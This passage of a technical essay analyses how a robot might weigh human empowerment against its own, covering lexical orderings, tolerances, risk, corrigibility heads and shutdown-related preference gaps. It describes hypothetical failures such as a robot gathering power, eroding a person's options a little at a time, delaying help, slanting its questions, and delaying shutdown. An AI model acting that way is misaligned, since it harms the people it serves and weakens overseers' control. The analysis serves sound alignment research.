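In a deterministic world, E_H takes only the values log2 1, log2 2, log2 3 and so on, and the argument about intervals no longer applies. An ordinary weighted sum can then reproduce the lexical ordering. As before, let R be the largest difference in E_R between any two options, so that λR is the most human empowerment the self-term can outweigh. This must be less than δ, the smallest non-zero difference in E_H between any two options. The human term therefore always wins if

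λ < δ / R.

When two options tie on E_H, any positive λ lets E_R decide, as the lexical ordering requires.

In the original example, δ is 1 bit and R is 6 bits, so any λ below 1/6 is certain to work. The bound is sufficient but not always necessary, since any λ below 1/2 kept that robot out of the lift.

The gap δ shrinks quickly as the person gains options. Going from N outcomes to N + 1 adds log2(1 + 1/N) bits, or about 1.44/N when N is large. The table gives the resulting bound on λ for a robot whose empowerment has a range of 20 bits.

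| Most outcomes the person can have | Smallest gap in E_H | λ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.19 bits | about 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 bits | about 7 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000014 bits | about 7 in 100 million |

A million outcomes is not many for a person who can move around a building and handle objects over several steps. A million outcomes correspond to about 20 bits of empowerment, and near 20, the single-precision numbers common in machine learning are spaced about 1.9 millionths apart. A computer that adds up the terms in single precision can therefore miss the smallest differences in human empowerment.

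In a noisy world, differences in human empowerment can be arbitrarily small. For example, a slight change in how reliably a door opens slightly changes the person's empowerment. So for any positive λ the designer picks, there could be two options whose difference in E_H is too small for that weight to preserve the priority of human empowerment.

### Nayebi's strict weight gaps

A designer can avoid this difficulty by giving each term a limited range and any breach a minimum size. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this for corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five separate utility functions, or "heads". In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, leaving the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the assigned task.

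Nayebi describes the heads as combined lexicographically by "strict weight gaps", but the agent actually maximizes a weighted sum. The weights α1 to α5 must satisfy three inequalities, which keep the safety heads from losing out to the heads below them. One of them is

α4 > (2B / |c_min|) · α5.

Here α5 is the weight on the task, α4 is the weight on avoiding side effects, and B is the largest size the task reward can have in either direction, so its range is 2B. The number c_min lies between −1 and 0 and appears to stand for the mildest breach of the side-effects head. Rearranging the inequality gives α5/α4 < |c_min|/(2B), which has the same form as λ < δ/R. This reading also fits Nayebi's remedy for a c_min very close to 0, which is to round the side-effects penalty up to fixed steps so that any breach is penalized by at least one full step.

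The theorems concern versions of the off-switch game, in which an assistant can act at once, wait for a person to approve the action, or switch itself off. In a single round, every optimal policy waits when it can, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, minimizes side effects, and only then pursues the task. This result assumes that the assistant maximizes the five heads exactly as specified. If it learns them or plans imperfectly, the probability of failure grows in proportion to the errors, and grows faster when safety margins are smaller. A further result, that people are better off on balance, assumes an overseer who switches the assistant off whenever its action has a lower expected value than shutdown.

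Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to copies that the agent makes of itself, provided that every safety margin exceeds 2·B_max·γ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one round ahead relative to an immediate one, and B_max is α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + Bα5. The margin for side effects is smaller than α4, and B_max is larger than 4α4 because the other three safety weights are larger than α4. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. As stated, the theorem covers only agents that give very little weight to later rounds.

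None of Nayebi's five heads measures empowerment, and none rewards the agent for its own power. The off-switch head compares how well the switch would work after the agent's action with how well it would have worked had the agent done nothing, so the agent gains nothing from collecting further options. The heads have a ceiling and a minimum step by construction. To use weight gaps for human and robot empowerment, a designer would have to supply a ceiling on E_R that holds even after the robot acquires new equipment, and a minimum step in E_H.

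### Does a lexical ordering silence the self-term?

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani reject a strict hierarchy because they think a robot following one would never consult its own empowerment.

1. Under a lexical ordering, the robot consults its own empowerment only when at least two options tie for the highest human empowerment.
2. One can always expect some small gradient in human empowerment, so that one option is at least slightly better for the person than the others.
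3. The options therefore never tie, and the robot maximizes human empowerment "above all else".
4. A robot that gives no weight to its own survival behaves badly in cases where almost anyone would want it to survive.

The argument depends on the claim that human empowerment always has a gradient. This is plausible for real machines, because even a small movement by the robot changes what the person can reach, see or hear, and the robot may have some effect on the person's channel at any distance. But the claim is false in Salge and Polani's own laser simulation, where human empowerment is flat once the robot is far enough from the person. A gradient in most places, however steep, also wouldn't rule out ties for the highest E_H, because two positions could block the laser equally well.

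The claim that there is always a gradient also matters for worries about a robot gathering power. If it is true, a lexical ordering never lets the self-term affect the robot's choice, so the term is harmless but also useless. Suppose the person has 3 bits of empowerment while the robot waits and 2.9999 bits while it fetches the tools, because its trip briefly blocks a corridor. The robot will wait for as long as this difference lasts, however useful the tools might be. If the claim is false, the robot's own empowerment decides every tie, and how much that matters depends on how common ties are.

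### The scratch and the robots

Salge and Polani support the last step of the argument with the example of a choice between a scratch to one person and the loss of every robot on earth. Unlike Asimov's Laws, a lexical ordering of empowerment gives different answers depending on how the designer measures human empowerment (E_H).

Suppose first that the scratch does not affect what the person can do. The options then tie on human empowerment over a short horizon. Destruction would reduce the robot's own empowerment to zero, so the robot scratches the person and survives. Most people would want this outcome, but the robot chooses it only because empowerment does not measure pain. It would just as readily scratch the person to get a slightly better set of tools.

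If the scratch makes the person's hand a little less reliable, E_H might fall from 3 bits to 2.999. Under the lexical ordering, the robot lets every robot be destroyed to prevent that loss of 0.001 bits. A weighted sum would avoid this result even with a very small weight λ on robot empowerment. If the robot stood to lose 6 bits, it would choose the scratch for any λ above about 1/6,000.

If the horizon is long enough to include the years without robots, the human term is higher for the scratch, so the lexical ordering gives the right answer without the self-term. The thought experiment is therefore an objection to combining strict priority with a short horizon. In that case, the self-term has to make up for the long-term effects that the human term leaves out, but under a lexical ordering it has no influence whenever the human term differs even slightly between the options.

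### The problem of risk

The comparisons so far assume that the robot knows what each option will lead to. When it doesn't, it compares expected values. A one-in-a-million chance that the person loses one bit lowers expected E_H by a millionth of a bit, and under a lexical ordering no gain in robot empowerment can make up for that. If fetching the tools carries such a chance and waiting carries none, the robot will never fetch them, even though the person would almost certainly lose nothing.

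Moral philosophers have debated the same difficulty in theories that put some duties absolutely above others. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised it in 2006, and Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) generalizes it to any view on which one consideration outweighs every amount of another. Such a view needs a rule for actions that have only some probability of violating the higher consideration. Huemer examines three possible rules and finds a problem with each.

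The strictest rule lets the higher consideration decide whenever an action has any chance of violating it. But almost any action has some tiny chance of breaking a forgotten promise, so a person who must never risk breaking a promise would be permitted to do almost nothing. The opposite rule lets the higher consideration decide only when the violation is certain. Since almost nothing is that certain, the priority would almost never apply.

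One might therefore choose a threshold, such as one in a million, and ignore smaller risks. Huemer objects that two actions may each fall just below the threshold while the pair exceeds it, so each is permissible but doing both is not. The objection is particularly serious for a robot that optimizes hard. Suppose it makes a thousand trips for equipment, each with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of reducing the person's empowerment by one bit. Each trip falls below the threshold, but the total risk is about 900 times the threshold. A robot that checks each action separately can do almost anything by dividing it into small enough steps.

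A lexical ordering of expected empowerment amounts to the strictest of these answers, though its effects are milder than they are for promises. The robot isn't paralysed, because waiting carries risks too, and some option always has the highest expected E_H. However, the robot's own empowerment loses its influence on what the robot does. If the robot assigns a slightly different risk to each option, exact ties in expected E_H become rare, which provides much of the support needed for Salge and Polani's claim about gradients.

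### Replies from defenders of lexical priority

Utilities with several dimensions can express absolute priority, because the dimensions are compared in order of importance. The robot that keeps separate totals for E_H and E_R already works this way. Another proposal is to give the worst outcome infinite disutility, but Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* shows why this fails. In its example, a doctor must choose between three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but trigger a deadly reaction with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so all three medicines come out equally bad, although the doctor should obviously choose the last. With several dimensions, the doctor can compare the probabilities of death first and other matters only afterwards.

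For small risks, Smith adopts an idea he credits to the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, that some risks are *de minimis*, or so small that one may legitimately ignore them. Smith acknowledges that defining these risks by low probability could destabilize the whole framework, so he instead counts a risk as negligible if its outcome would be sufficiently abnormal, whatever its probability. The robot could then ignore the chance that its trip to the tool room sets off some freak accident, but not the chance that it meets the person in a narrow corridor. To implement this, a designer would need a measure of how abnormal an outcome is, which the probabilities used to compute empowerment do not provide.

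Another reply is to cap the total value of the lesser good. In Smith's example, one person's headache has a utility of −1, two people's headaches −1.5, three people's −1.75 and so on, so no number of headaches is as bad as a death, which has a utility of −2. Smith objects that this places different values on different people's wellbeing, since the tenth person's headache hardly counts. The objection does not apply to a robot's self-term, because counting the robot's tenth bit for less than its first wrongs nobody. But risk is still a problem, because with these figures an even chance of a death is no worse than one certain headache. Making the death a million times worse would shrink the acceptable risk but not eliminate it.

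Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* defends moral constraints more generally. Lee-Stronach argues that critics have failed to distinguish several types of non-consequentialist theory, and proves formal results about what these types can and cannot achieve under uncertainty.

A very small weight imitates the lexical ordering when results are certain, but lets the robot ignore the tiniest risks, and only those, when they are not. With λ at 7 in 100 million, a gain of 20 robot bits counts for 1.4 millionths of a human bit, so it outweighs a one-in-a-million chance that the person loses a bit, but not a two-in-a-million chance. The robot can't escape this limit by splitting an action into small steps, because the expected losses add up along with the gains. Such a weight may be the better choice for a designer who finds the strict ordering too cautious, as long as something keeps the range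 of E_R from growing.

### How a robot could learn a lexical policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Skalse and colleagues adapt two common types of algorithm to handle several rewards in order of priority. One type estimates the value of each action in each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action. The lexical version keeps a separate estimate for each reward and chooses an action as follows.

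1. Keep the actions whose estimated value for the top-priority reward is within a small tolerance of the best.
2. Among these, keep the actions within the tolerance of the best for the next reward, and continue down the list.
3. Choose at random among the actions that remain.

The algorithm uses a tolerance because learned estimates are never exactly equal, even when the true values are. Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexically optimal policy if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. They acknowledge that this gap is generally unknown in advance. For any tolerance τ, the eventual loss on the top-priority reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 1 when τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99.

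The other type of algorithm adjusts the policy directly. It improves the top-priority reward, then improves the next one while keeping the first within a small tolerance of the level already achieved. A multiplier enforces this by giving the first reward more weight whenever it falls too low. At any moment, the agent is therefore trying to increase a weighted sum of the rewards, but the weights change with the level of the first reward, unlike a fixed λ. The quality of the result depends on the underlying algorithm, and the policy may be only a local optimum.

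With either method, the agent learns a safe policy, but its behavior during training is not safe. For the value-based algorithm to meet its convergence conditions, a robot in the building would have to keep trying the lift.

None of the empowerment experiments described so far used a lexical rule. Skalse and colleagues tested lexical agents that put safety first, though with ordinary rewards rather than empowerment. They ran each algorithm ten times in three simulated environments, with avoiding a cost as the first priority and earning reward as the second.

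In one environment, the agent tries to reach a goal across a large grid with some unsafe squares. At each step it has a one-in-ten chance of being pushed in a random direction. The lexical agent that learned action values was the safest but earned no reward. This may be the problem of risk in practice, since an agent that gives absolute priority to avoiding unsafe squares has good reason to avoid any route where a push could land it on one. Two lexical agents of the other type were about as safe as most of their competitors and earned the most reward, so the outcome also depends on how the agent learns.

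The most troubling result for a robot with a self-term comes from a simulated road junction with dense traffic. The agent received a penalty of 1 for every collision and a reward of 10 for reaching its destination. None of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions, and all incurred about the same penalty as an agent that acted at random. The lexical agents still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agents at least achieved something. If human empowerment were the first priority and the robot's own empowerment the second, the same failure would produce a robot that couldn't learn to help the person but learned to increase its own power.

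## Exact ties, near-ties and tolerances

Exact ties on human empowerment (E_H) are common in a deterministic world, because two options tie whenever they leave the person with the same number of outcomes, even if the outcomes are completely different. An option that leaves the person eight rooms in the east wing and one that leaves them eight in the west wing both give 3 bits, even if the person's desk is in the east wing. A short horizon adds ties, because many of the robot's actions have no effect on the person within a few steps.

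Most of these ties disappear when there is noise or when positions and speeds are continuous, because E_H then changes slightly with almost anything the robot does. An exact tie would require two real numbers to be equal, which is unlikely unless the robot has no effect on the person.

A robot that learns E_H from experience can miss a real tie between two actions because its estimates of E_H for them differ. Skalse and colleagues warn that an algorithm may wrongly discard one of the actions as inferior if its tolerance shrinks faster than this difference does.

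### What decides a near-tie when estimates are noisy

Suppose the robot's estimate of E_H for each option has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. Waiting and collecting the tools both leave the person with 3 bits, but the robot might estimate 2.93 for one and 3.06 for the other. A strict lexical rule takes the option with the higher estimate, so the estimation error determines the choice and the robot picks each option about half the time. The self-term has no influence because the estimates never tie, even though the person is equally well off either way.

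Decision analysts call a related effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who takes the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because an option is more likely to come out on top if its estimate is too high. With three options that are equally good for the person and errors of 0.1 bits, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.085 bits on average. With a thousand such options, it is too high by about 0.32 bits. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the paper recalculates the average disappointment in a simulation and confirms that it shrinks as the true values move apart, so the curse is worst among near-ties.

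Estimation errors do no harm when they decide between equally good options, but a robot that searches widely also considers many worse ones. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. Among the three options in the shared building, the lift gets the highest estimate in about 2 percent of decisions, although taking it leaves the person with 2 bits instead of 3. Now suppose the robot finds a thousand variations on taking the lift, each leaving the person with 2 bits and each with an independent error. The highest of these thousand estimates averages about 3.6 bits, while the higher of the two estimates for waiting and collecting the tools averages about 3.3. The robot will usually take the lift in some form, even though it gives absolute priority to its estimate of human empowerment. In practice, similar options would probably have similar errors, which weakens the effect, but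 searching more options still makes a serious overestimate more likely.

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which moves each estimate towards the average for comparable options, and moves it further when the data are noisier. This method would help the robot if it treated the thousand variations as a group with an average of 2 bits, but it would not help with waiting and the tools. Two equally noisy estimates that move towards the same average by the same proportion stay in the same order, and a lexical rule uses only their order.

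### Tolerances

The usual fix is a tolerance, ε, like the one in Skalse and colleagues' algorithm. The robot then uses the self-term to choose among all options within ε of the best E_H. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, then with a tolerance of 0.5 bits, waiting and collecting the tools will nearly always count as tied and the lift will be excluded, so the robot collects the tools. The tolerance has to be larger than the errors but smaller than any loss the designer wants to prevent. If the errors are about 0.5 bits, no tolerance can reliably preserve ties and also exclude an option that loses one bit.

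A tolerance also gives robot empowerment more influence than it has in a strict ordering. For losses of human empowerment up to ε, the priority is reversed, because any gain in robot empowerment outweighs the loss. A weighted sum would accept such a loss only if the gain were large enough in proportion to it.

Designers can instead set a fixed threshold for the higher-priority quantity. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) traces this approach to a 1998 algorithm by Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári, which counts any value above the threshold as equal to it. With a threshold of 2.5 bits, waiting and collecting the tools both count as 2.5 and the lift as 2, so the robot collects the tools. With a threshold of 2 bits, all three options tie and the robot takes the lift, which gives it the most empowerment. A threshold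 doesn't protect any empowerment a person has above it. If a person has 10 bits and the threshold is 2.5, the robot can reduce that to 2.5 for any gain in its own empowerment.

Well-chosen tolerances can work well. In a continuous world, a robot always has infinitely many actions that are almost as good as the best one. In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) call the set of tolerated actions the "action indifference space", and they try to find as many such actions as possible to leave more room for the lower-priority task. In a simulated navigation task that ranked avoiding an obstacle above reaching a goal, their agent had no collisions while it learned to reach the goal. None of the five methods they compared it with maintained the obstacle avoidance learned earlier.

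Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that the designer has to set these tolerances by hand, which is difficult when the values are learned estimates. They suggest examining the estimates in important situations and choosing a tolerance that excludes unwanted actions. In the shared building, this would require the designer to have thought of the lift. Deliberately making the indifference space large would also be risky when the lower-priority aim is the robot's own empowerment, because the robot would use the extra room to pursue that aim.

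### When the robot puts off helping

Tercan and Prabhu found that learning algorithms with thresholds or tolerances can fail at their top-priority task. In one of their mazes, the agent's main aim is to reach a goal and its secondary aim is to avoid bad squares. The agent gets a reward only at the goal, and discounting makes this reward worth less the further away the agent is. With a fixed threshold at the full reward, only the last move into the goal meets it, so the agent ignores the bad squares everywhere else. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the agent could still reach the goal later, so it never needs to go there.

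A tolerance measured from the best available action leads to a similar problem. If it is a percentage of the best value, it permits detours up to a certain length, but the agent can keep repeating a permitted detour and never arrive. Tercan and Prabhu show that when the tolerance is a fixed amount, the agent can follow the right path through their maze only if the discount factor γ is below about 0.62, although designers usually set it close to 1.

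A robot with a self-term could put off helping a person in the same way. Suppose the person needs the robot to unlock a room, and delaying by one step lowers the long-run total of E_H by less than ε. The robot can then spend the next step collecting equipment instead, and the step after that, and so on indefinitely, without ever deciding against unlocking the room.

Tercan and Prabhu also cite Peter Vamplew and colleagues, who showed that thresholded learning can fail when the top-priority reward accumulates along the way instead of coming at the end, because the algorithm doesn't account for what the agent has already received. Human empowerment has a value at every step, so a robot that maximizes it over time faces this kind of problem.

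As an alternative, Tercan and Prabhu propose an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. It improves one aim until that aim reaches its threshold, then looks for changes that improve the next aim without lowering the earlier ones. In one maze where the older approach fails, 7 out of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90 percent of episodes. In another maze, 4 out of 10 did. An optional feature lets the algorithm sacrifice any excess above a higher-priority aim's threshold. This is sensible for an aim such as arriving within half an hour, where spare minutes have little value, but for human empowerment it would let the robot reduce the person's empowerment all the way to the threshold.

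### How tolerated losses add up

A tolerance can also allow the robot to take away most of a person's options a little at a time. Suppose the person starts with 8 bits, or 256 outcomes, and the tolerance is 0.01 bits. At each step, the robot can gain control of one more part of the building in a way it can't undo, which reduces the person's options by about 0.7 percent. This costs the person 0.01 bits, so it ties with leaving the building alone, and the robot does it because its own empowerment rises. At the next step, the robot compares its options again, starting from the person's reduced empowerment. After 500 steps,

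500 × 0.01 bits = 5 bits, and 2^5 = 32.

The person now has 3 bits, or 8 outcomes, which is a 32-fold loss. The robot has followed its rule at every step.

This worst case occurs only if the robot gains something from each loss and cannot quickly restore the person's options. A robot that optimizes hard will take every tolerated loss from which it gains anything. If it could restore all the person's options in a single step, the best available action would still give the person 8 bits, and the tolerance would rule out anything below 7.99.

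The drift is much slower if the robot applies the tolerance to the long-run total of E_H instead of its value at the next step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a permanent loss of x bits lowers the total by about 100x bits. A tolerance of 0.01 then permits a permanent loss of only 0.0001 bits per decision, but these losses still add up, reaching 0.05 bits over 500 steps. Skalse and colleagues prove that no general bound better than τ/(1 − γ) is possible for a tolerance τ, using an example in which an agent gives up the tolerated amount at every step forever.

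Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, instead have the designer choose δ, the most the agent may sacrifice over the whole run. The algorithm then allows each decision to sacrifice at most (1 − γ)δ, which is 0.0001 if δ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99. Such a small tolerance can prevent serious drift, but it can't absorb estimation errors a thousand times larger. Tercan and Prabhu similarly object that tolerances small enough for the guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want.

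Another solution is to measure every option from a fixed baseline, such as the 8 bits the person had at the start. With a total tolerance of 0.5 bits, the robot may not let the person fall below 7.5 bits if any available option avoids it, however many steps the robot takes. A robot that optimizes hard will probably use the whole allowance, which removes about 29 percent of the person's options, but it will then stop reducing them.

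A fixed baseline can go out of date, however. If the person acquires new equipment and their empowerment rises to 12 bits, the robot can take away 4.5 bits before it reaches the limit. The designer could raise the baseline whenever the person's empowerment reaches a new high, but then a brief peak, such as when the person stands at a junction of corridors, would set a standard the person could not maintain. The robot could also compare each option with what the person would have had if the robot had done nothing since the start. This standard is better in principle, but the robot's prediction of that alternative history becomes less reliable over time. Restarting the prediction from the current situation at each step would bring the drift back.

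### Why tolerances make choices intransitive

A tolerance can make the robot's ranking inconsistent, even without a long sequence of steps. Suppose the tolerance is again 0.01 bits and the robot has three options.

| Option | E_H | E_R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.000 bits | 2 bits |
| B | 2.992 bits | 4 bits |
| C | 2.984 bits | 6 bits |

A and B differ in human empowerment by no more than the tolerance, so the robot prefers B, which gives it more empowerment. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.016 bits, which is more than the tolerance, so the robot prefers A to C, and its preferences form a cycle.

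The psychologist Amos Tversky studied this pattern in 1969 and called the rule behind it a lexicographic semiorder. The term "semiorder" comes from Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). Economists had generally assumed that someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C. Luce dropped this assumption because people can't notice arbitrarily small differences in value. A semiorder on its own never produces a circle. If the robot compared only human empowerment, it would prefer A to C and have no preference within the other two pairs. The circle appears when the robot uses the self-term to decide those two pairs.

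The robot's choice depends on which options are available. If it considers all three and keeps those within 0.01 bits of the highest E_H, it chooses B. If A then becomes unavailable, it switches to C, even though it would not have chosen A. If it meets the options one at a time, it may go from A to B and then from B to C, which are the first two steps of the drift described above.

Researchers disagree about whether people's preferences form cycles like this. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argue that there is no unambiguous evidence of such cycles. A robot programmed with a tolerance and a self-term will have cyclic preferences whether or not people do.

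Rounding avoids the circle. Skalse and colleagues mention that one can store values with less precision and use the rounding error as the tolerance. If the robot rounds E_H to the nearest tenth of a bit, every option falls into a fixed class, and two options tie exactly when they are in the same class. Rounding also limits drift to the width of one class, as long as some option keeps the person in that class. But some very similar options will fall on opposite sides of a boundary. The robot treats 2.949 and 2.951 as different because they round to 2.9 and 3.0, while it treats 2.951 and 3.049 as equal. Near a boundary, estimation errors again determine the choice. Wider classes make this less common but let the robot take more empowerment from the person.

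### Four ways to break a tie

The robot's own empowerment is only one possible tie-breaker. In the shared building, this tie-breaker makes the robot collect the tools instead of waiting. The robot then has the readiness that Salge and Polani value, but it would also collect anything else that increased its own empowerment without lowering the person's measured empowerment.

The robot could choose at random, as Skalse and colleagues' algorithm does after its last priority. If it did so as soon as options tied on E_H, it would collect the tools half the time. That probability depends on how the designer lists the options. If fetching the keys, fetching the tools and fetching both are separate options and all tie with waiting, the robot fetches something three times out of four. Choosing at random also makes the robot harder to predict, which may reduce the person's empowerment.

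With inaction as the default, the robot waits. This rule is predictable and gives the robot no reason to accumulate anything. But the robot would also let its battery run down if the effect on the person came after the horizon. The designer must also decide what counts as inaction. A robot holding a heavy door open could keep holding it or let go, and either could count as "doing nothing".

Finally, the robot could ask the person whether they want it to collect the tools. Their answer can reflect things that empowerment leaves out, such as whether they have any use for the tools. Asking might also break the tie by raising E_H. If the person can decide whether the robot collects the tools, and can sense the result, their 8 possible outcomes become 16 and E_H rises to 4 bits. A robot using a lexical ordering would then ask, if the designer's model counts the person's reply as an action and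 the horizon is long enough to include its effect.

Ties may be so common that asking about each one would be a nuisance. The person could instead give general instructions, for example that the robot may recharge but should not take over shared equipment without permission. The quality of the person's answers also depends on how well the robot describes the options. If the self-term influences how the robot phrases the question, the robot may make the option that increases its own empowerment sound more useful than it is.

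### Indifference and preference gaps

Another proposal is to replace indifference with a preference gap. If a robot is indifferent between two options, any small improvement to one makes the robot prefer it. Someone who is indifferent between two identical banknotes, for example, will prefer either one if it comes with an extra cent. If the robot instead has a preference gap, it prefers neither option, and a small improvement to one does not change this. Similarly, a person who can't rank a career in law against one in music usually still can't if the law firm adds a dollar to its salary.

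The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses this distinction in a proposal for AI agents that don't resist shutdown. The agent would have a preference between two futures only if it shuts down at the same time in both. It would have a preference gap between futures in which it shuts down at different times, so a small benefit would not give it a reason to delay shutdown. If it were indifferent instead, any small benefit from staying on would break the tie.

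When options tie exactly on E_H, the human term is indifferent between them. A lexical ordering then lets robot empowerment decide, just as an extra cent would break a tie between two equally good options. One could try to prevent this with a preference gap. Copying Thornley's proposal directly would give the robot preferences only between options with the same E_R. In the shared building, waiting, collecting the tools and taking the lift give the robot 2, 6 and 8 bits, so it would have no preference between any of them. Nothing in its preferences would keep it from taking the lift, and human empowerment would lose its priority.

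A better version of the rule ranks options by E_H when their E_H values differ by more than ε, and otherwise has no preference, whatever their E_R. Dropping the self-term in this way leaves Luce's semiorder. The robot still ranks the lift below the other two options. It has no preference between waiting and the tools, even if the tools would add 1,000 bits to its own empowerment. If ε is 0.01, an extra 0.005 bits for the person would not break the tie either, so this is a preferential gap rather than indifference. The rule also removes the preference cycle among A, B and C.

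The robot still has to do something, but its preferences don't determine what. The designer must have it choose at random, do nothing or ask, and the choice among these can matter a great deal. Suppose that at each of 500 steps, one option permanently reduces the person's empowerment by 0.01 bits and another doesn't reduce it at all. The person loses 2.5 bits on average if the robot chooses at random, 5 bits if the self-term decides, and none if the robot does nothing.

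Thornley suggests a further rule for agents with preference gaps: never choose an option worse than one already turned down. This would nearly eliminate the drift. Once the robot has turned down an option leaving the person with 8 bits, it may not later choose one leaving them with less than 7.99. The rule works like a fixed baseline. It requires the robot to remember what it has turned down, and it gives no guidance when every remaining option is worse than one the robot has turned down.

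A preference gap is also difficult to train. Many learning algorithms give each option a single score. Two scores are either equal, in which case any bonus breaks the tie, or one is higher, so they can represent indifference but not a gap. The designer would have to build the gap into the rule that turns scores into actions. Even then, a robot previously trained to increase E_R might keep collecting equipment whenever its preferences don't determine which option to choose.

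A gap that removes the self-term's dangers also removes its benefits. If recharging and running out of power differ by less than ε for the person within the horizon, the robot has no preference between them. To keep it running, the designer would need separate rules against breakdowns, which the self-term otherwise makes unnecessary.

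## Where human empowerment is flat or saturated

A robot with a self-term uses it to choose between options that leave the person with the same measured empowerment, E_H. In a flat region, none of the robot's options change E_H, so the self-term decides between all of them. Saturation is the special case in which E_H is already at the highest value its definition allows. The more common these situations are, the more of the robot's behaviour the self-term governs.

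### A person and a robot on a grid

Suppose a person stands on a large open grid and at each step can move in four directions or stay put. In three steps they can reach every cell at most three moves away, which is 1 + 4 + 8 + 12 = 25 cells, so E_H is log2 25, or 4.64 bits. A robot stands still on another cell, which the person can't enter. The person senses only their own location.

| Robot's distance from the person | Cells the person can reach | E_H |
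|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 22 | 4.46 bits |
| 2 moves, in a straight line | 23 | 4.52 bits |
| 2 moves, diagonally | 24 | 4.58 bits |
| 3 moves | 24 | 4.58 bits |
| 4 moves or more | 25 | 4.64 bits |

A robot next to the person takes away its own cell and the two behind it, because walking around it takes two extra steps. A more distant robot takes away fewer cells, and one at least four moves away takes none.

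The robot's position therefore affects E_H on only 24 cells. On a 100 by 100 grid, with the person well away from the edges, the robot could stand on 9,975 other cells, and E_H is 4.64 bits for all of them.

If the robot is among those cells and can't leave them in its next move, a weighted sum scores each option at 4.64 + λ · E_R. The option with the highest E_R therefore wins for every positive λ, whether λ is 0.4 or one billionth. A lexical ordering gives the same result, because all the options tie on E_H and E_R breaks the tie. A smaller weight limits how much human empowerment the robot will give up to increase its own, so it has no effect on the robot's choice when every option leaves human empowerment the same.

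A tolerance makes the region larger. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the robot also ignores the loss of a single cell, which lowers the person's empowerment by 0.06 bits. The robot's position then matters on only 8 cells instead of 24.

### The laser simulation

In the laser simulation in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, human empowerment is flat where the robot is far from the person. Salge and Polani explain that a robot that far away can't interact with anything the person does or senses, so its exact position makes no difference. The flat region is larger when the person is across the room from the beam, because the robot then has no reason to block it.

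This is compatible with their claim that human empowerment always has some small gradient, if that claim is about the real world. A distant robot makes noise, uses electricity and wears out the floor, and over several years some of this will probably affect what the person can do. But the robot acts on E_H as its model computes it, so a gradient missing from the model has no effect on what the robot does. The simulation records only the person's position and covers only a limited number of future steps, and any robot that has to compute E_H quickly will need similar shortcuts.

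A robot that learns its model from experience will seldom find E_H exactly flat. Salge and Polani note that uncertainty lowers empowerment in the same way whether it comes from the world or from gaps in the model, so the robot will compute a slightly lower E_H for situations in which it has rarely observed the person. Under a strict lexical ordering, it would then prefer familiar situations even though the difference doesn't matter to the person. With a tolerance large enough to absorb these errors, the robot would treat the situations as equal.

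The robot's behaviour also depends on how it uses the map of E_H. Salge and Polani say it can either move to the best neighbouring position or find the best position anywhere and plan a route to it. Suppose the person is waiting at the beam and the robot is at the far end of the room. If the robot compares only its next positions, they all have the same E_H, so the self-term decides where it goes. If it plans a route, it will find the position that blocks the beam and go there. Planning therefore removes the flat region wherever the robot can still reach a useful position, but Salge and Polani say that computing empowerment for every state is infeasible in general.

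### At the ceiling and at zero

On the open grid, a person with no robot nearby has the most empowerment that three steps allow. The robot can't raise E_H, but it can lower it by coming closer. Saturation therefore removes the robot's reasons to help but not its reasons to avoid obstructing. The robot then uses the self-term to choose among all the options that keep E_H at its maximum.

E_H can reach its maximum in the designer's model even though the person may still have a great deal to gain. If the model includes only walking and carrying things, a healthy adult in a house with every door open is at the maximum. Teaching them a language would add nothing to E_H, because the model has no action for speaking.

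E_H can also be flat at zero. A dead person's empowerment is zero over any horizon, whatever the robot does.

Living people can temporarily have zero empowerment. Suppose the robot predicts that a sleeping person will not act for several hours, and its horizon is ten minutes. E_H is then zero whatever the robot does, even if it rearranges the whole house. Someone locked in a room also has little or no empowerment, but the robot can raise E_H if it can unlock the door in time for the person to use it within the horizon. If the key is too far away, a robot with a short horizon has no more reason to fetch it than to do anything else. The measure can therefore fail to protect the people with the least power, because they may need help that takes longer than the horizon.

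### Harm beyond the horizon

In the dungeon game of Guckelsberger and colleagues, the companion at first failed to protect the player when the player's death was beyond its planning horizon. Suppose the player has three health points, each enemy shot removes one, and the companion looks two steps ahead. After two steps the player will still be alive and able to do everything as before, whether or not the companion shoots the enemy. E_H is therefore the same for both actions, and the other terms determine the companion's choice.

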